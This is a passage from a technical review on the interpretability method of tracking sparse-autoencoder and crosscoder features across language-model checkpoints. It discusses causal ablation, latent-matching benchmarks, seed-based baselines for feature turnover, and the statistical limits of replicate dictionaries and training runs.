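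Latents can recur reliably without affecting the behaviour that researchers want to explain. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Latents specific to one model recurred across crosscoder seeds, but removing them had no detectable task-specific effect compared with removing random latents of similar magnitude.

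A large effect at the later checkpoint is also not enough, because the claim is about a difference between checkpoints. Chen and colleagues removed the latents involved in the connections that fine-tuning had changed. On 4,816 test prompts, removing them had an average effect 12 times that of removing a matched random group. But the evidence that this effect was specific to one stage of training reversed in two of three settings, and the third failed a quality check. They therefore claim that fine-tuning changed the pattern of activity, but not that it changed a mechanism.

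Finally, a feature may have no visible effect because the model cannot yet express it. *Learning to Read Out* gives the example of Pythia-1B at step 1,000, given the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". The output matrix from that step ranks "is" above "are", while the final checkpoint's matrix, applied to the same internal state, correctly ranks "are" higher. If removing a feature changes nothing at an early checkpoint, the measurement is worth repeating with a later output matrix.

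### Judging matches by function

The same kinds of measurement can show whether a matching method pairs the right latents. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the 2026 submission *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders* evaluates several methods this way, including cosine similarity and optimal transport, which matches whole sets of latents to minimize the total mismatch. It compares the effects of removing matched latents and tests whether one latent in a pair can substitute for the other.

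A substitution test replaces a latent's contribution to the reconstruction with that of its partner. If the two describe the same feature, the reconstruction and the model's predictions should barely change. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) applies this test to dictionaries from different layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and also has a language model judge whether 100 sampled pairs have similar meanings. Its method produced substantially more pairs judged similar than the alternatives did, but was merely competitive with them on the substitution measures. A method that pairs latents with similar meanings may therefore not be the best at pairing latents that can replace each other.

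Decoder cosines can be even more misleading. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found that in a poor dictionary, up to 77% of the latents matched to a true feature had no causal effect, compared with 9% in an excellent one. Some of these inert latents had cosines of almost exactly 1.

These benchmarks do not transfer directly to training checkpoints. A substitution can fail even if the match is correct, because the feature's direction has changed between checkpoints. The researcher would first have to align the two activation spaces, or else compare the effects of removing each latent at its own checkpoint.

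Some studies combine several of the five steps, but none of the three described here follows one activation latent through all five at two pretraining checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* repeats its crosscoder fits and trains probes with controls. It also removes latents, choosing them on one half of the examples and measuring their effect on the other, but its crosscoders describe the output matrix, while its probes use the internal state. Stecher and colleagues combine lineages with removal tests and direct measurements of the activations, but do not use recurrence counts. Fujisawa and Kondo test recurrence and causal effect, but on a fine-tuned model.

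### Turnover in a whole population

The same problem arises when a researcher counts changes across the whole dictionary. Suppose 65% of latents match between two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds, and 55% match between checkpoints. Not all of the 45% that go unmatched between checkpoints can be counted as turnover, because 35% would go unmatched even if the model had not changed.

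Subtracting 35% from 45% leaves 10%, but this correction is rough because some of the changed features would have gone unmatched anyway. If the changed features were as reproducible as the rest, the turnover would be 0.10/0.65, or about 15%.

The latents that changed may not be typical. Suppose half the latents have a 95% chance of matching between seeds and the other half have a 35% chance, which gives the same average of 65%. A turnover of 10.5% would explain the lower match rate if only the more reproducible latents changed, but the turnover would have to be 29% if only the less reproducible ones did.

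The baseline can also differ between checkpoints. In a simple model, each dictionary recovers any given feature with probability $p$ at the earlier checkpoint and $q$ at the later one. The match rates within the two checkpoints are then proportional to $p^2$ and $q^2$, and the rate between them to $pq$. With no turnover, the rate between checkpoints is therefore the geometric mean of the two seed rates:

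$$m_{\text{between}} = \sqrt{m_{\text{early}}\,m_{\text{late}}}$$

If the seed rates are 46.5% and 65%, their geometric mean is 55%, so the whole apparent change could come from the earlier dictionaries being less reproducible. The rate falls below the geometric mean when some features are easier to recover at one checkpoint and others at the other, even if no features appeared or vanished.

A rate far above the geometric mean suggests that the dictionaries are not independent. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares models before and after removing some of their weights. Only 1.1 to 3.9% of latents matched between seeds, but 50 to 80% matched between the original and lightly pruned models. Since a pruned model can't be more similar to the original than the original is to itself, the gap probably arose because the comparison between models used dictionaries with the same seed, while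 the baseline used different seeds. For dictionaries that share starting weights, a suitable baseline is a null step or a pair trained from those same weights on different samples of text.

The uncertainty in a match rate depends on the number of dictionaries, not the number of pairs. Twenty dictionaries form 190 pairs, but one bad dictionary affects 19 of them. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore treats pairwise comparisons as dependent. A researcher can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole dictionaries.

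Instead of subtracting, it is often better to count the latents that recur in at least 18 of 20 dictionaries at one checkpoint and at most 2 of 20 at the other. For each of these latents, the difference is significant under Fisher's exact test after correction for 16,384 latents. The count omits latents that reproduce poorly, so it is a conservative estimate of how many changed.

### What replicates cannot settle

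Training more dictionaries with different seeds does not remove a bias they all share. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows, in a simplified model, that the training objective itself can favour merging or splitting features, even with unlimited data. Every replicate may therefore contain the same error.

Shared bias can also make a gradual change look sudden. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that a dictionary recovers a feature whenever its prevalence is above a threshold that depends on the dictionary's size. Below that threshold, the theorem gives no guarantee. A feature that becomes slightly more prevalent could therefore go from 1 of 20 dictionaries to 19 of 20, and Fisher's test would correctly detect a difference in recovery even though the feature existed at both checkpoints. The researcher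 could retrain the dictionaries for both checkpoints on text with more legal documents. If the latent then recurs often at the earlier checkpoint too, the feature was probably already there but too rare in the original text for most dictionaries to learn it.

The choice of text can introduce another shared bias. When Fujisawa and Kondo gave both sides of a crosscoder identical activations from the base model, none of the 12 crosscoders had latents specific to one side. When they gave the two sides activations from different halves of the data, they found 50 to 200 times as many such latents as in the real comparison. These latents recurred across seeds about as reliably as those in the real comparison, although both sides came from the same model.

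A split feature can also pass the recurrence test. If one apostrophe latent recurs in 19 dictionaries from the earlier checkpoint, and three narrower ones recur in 19 from the later checkpoint, a researcher would count one death and three births. The researcher should check whether the earlier latent fires wherever the narrower ones do. If it does, a probe can test whether the model's activations at the earlier checkpoint already distinguish "we'll" from "don't". Similar probe accuracy at both checkpoints would suggest that only the way the dictionaries divide the feature had changed.

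All 40 dictionaries also come from the same training run of the language model. They can establish that this run acquired a feature between two checkpoints, but adding more dictionaries from this run would not show whether other runs acquire it at the same time, or at all. PolyPythias has ten runs at some model sizes, including the original. If the feature appeared in the same interval in nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share of runs in which it appears then would still extend from about 55% to nearly 100%.

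Comparing two training recipes requires repeated runs for the same reason. Chen and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning four times and DPO four times, with 29 steps in each run. Every supervised run moved further from the base model than any DPO run. If the recipe made no difference, the probability of such a complete separation would be at most 2/70, or about 3%. Comparing more dictionaries or more pairs of these runs would not change that limit.
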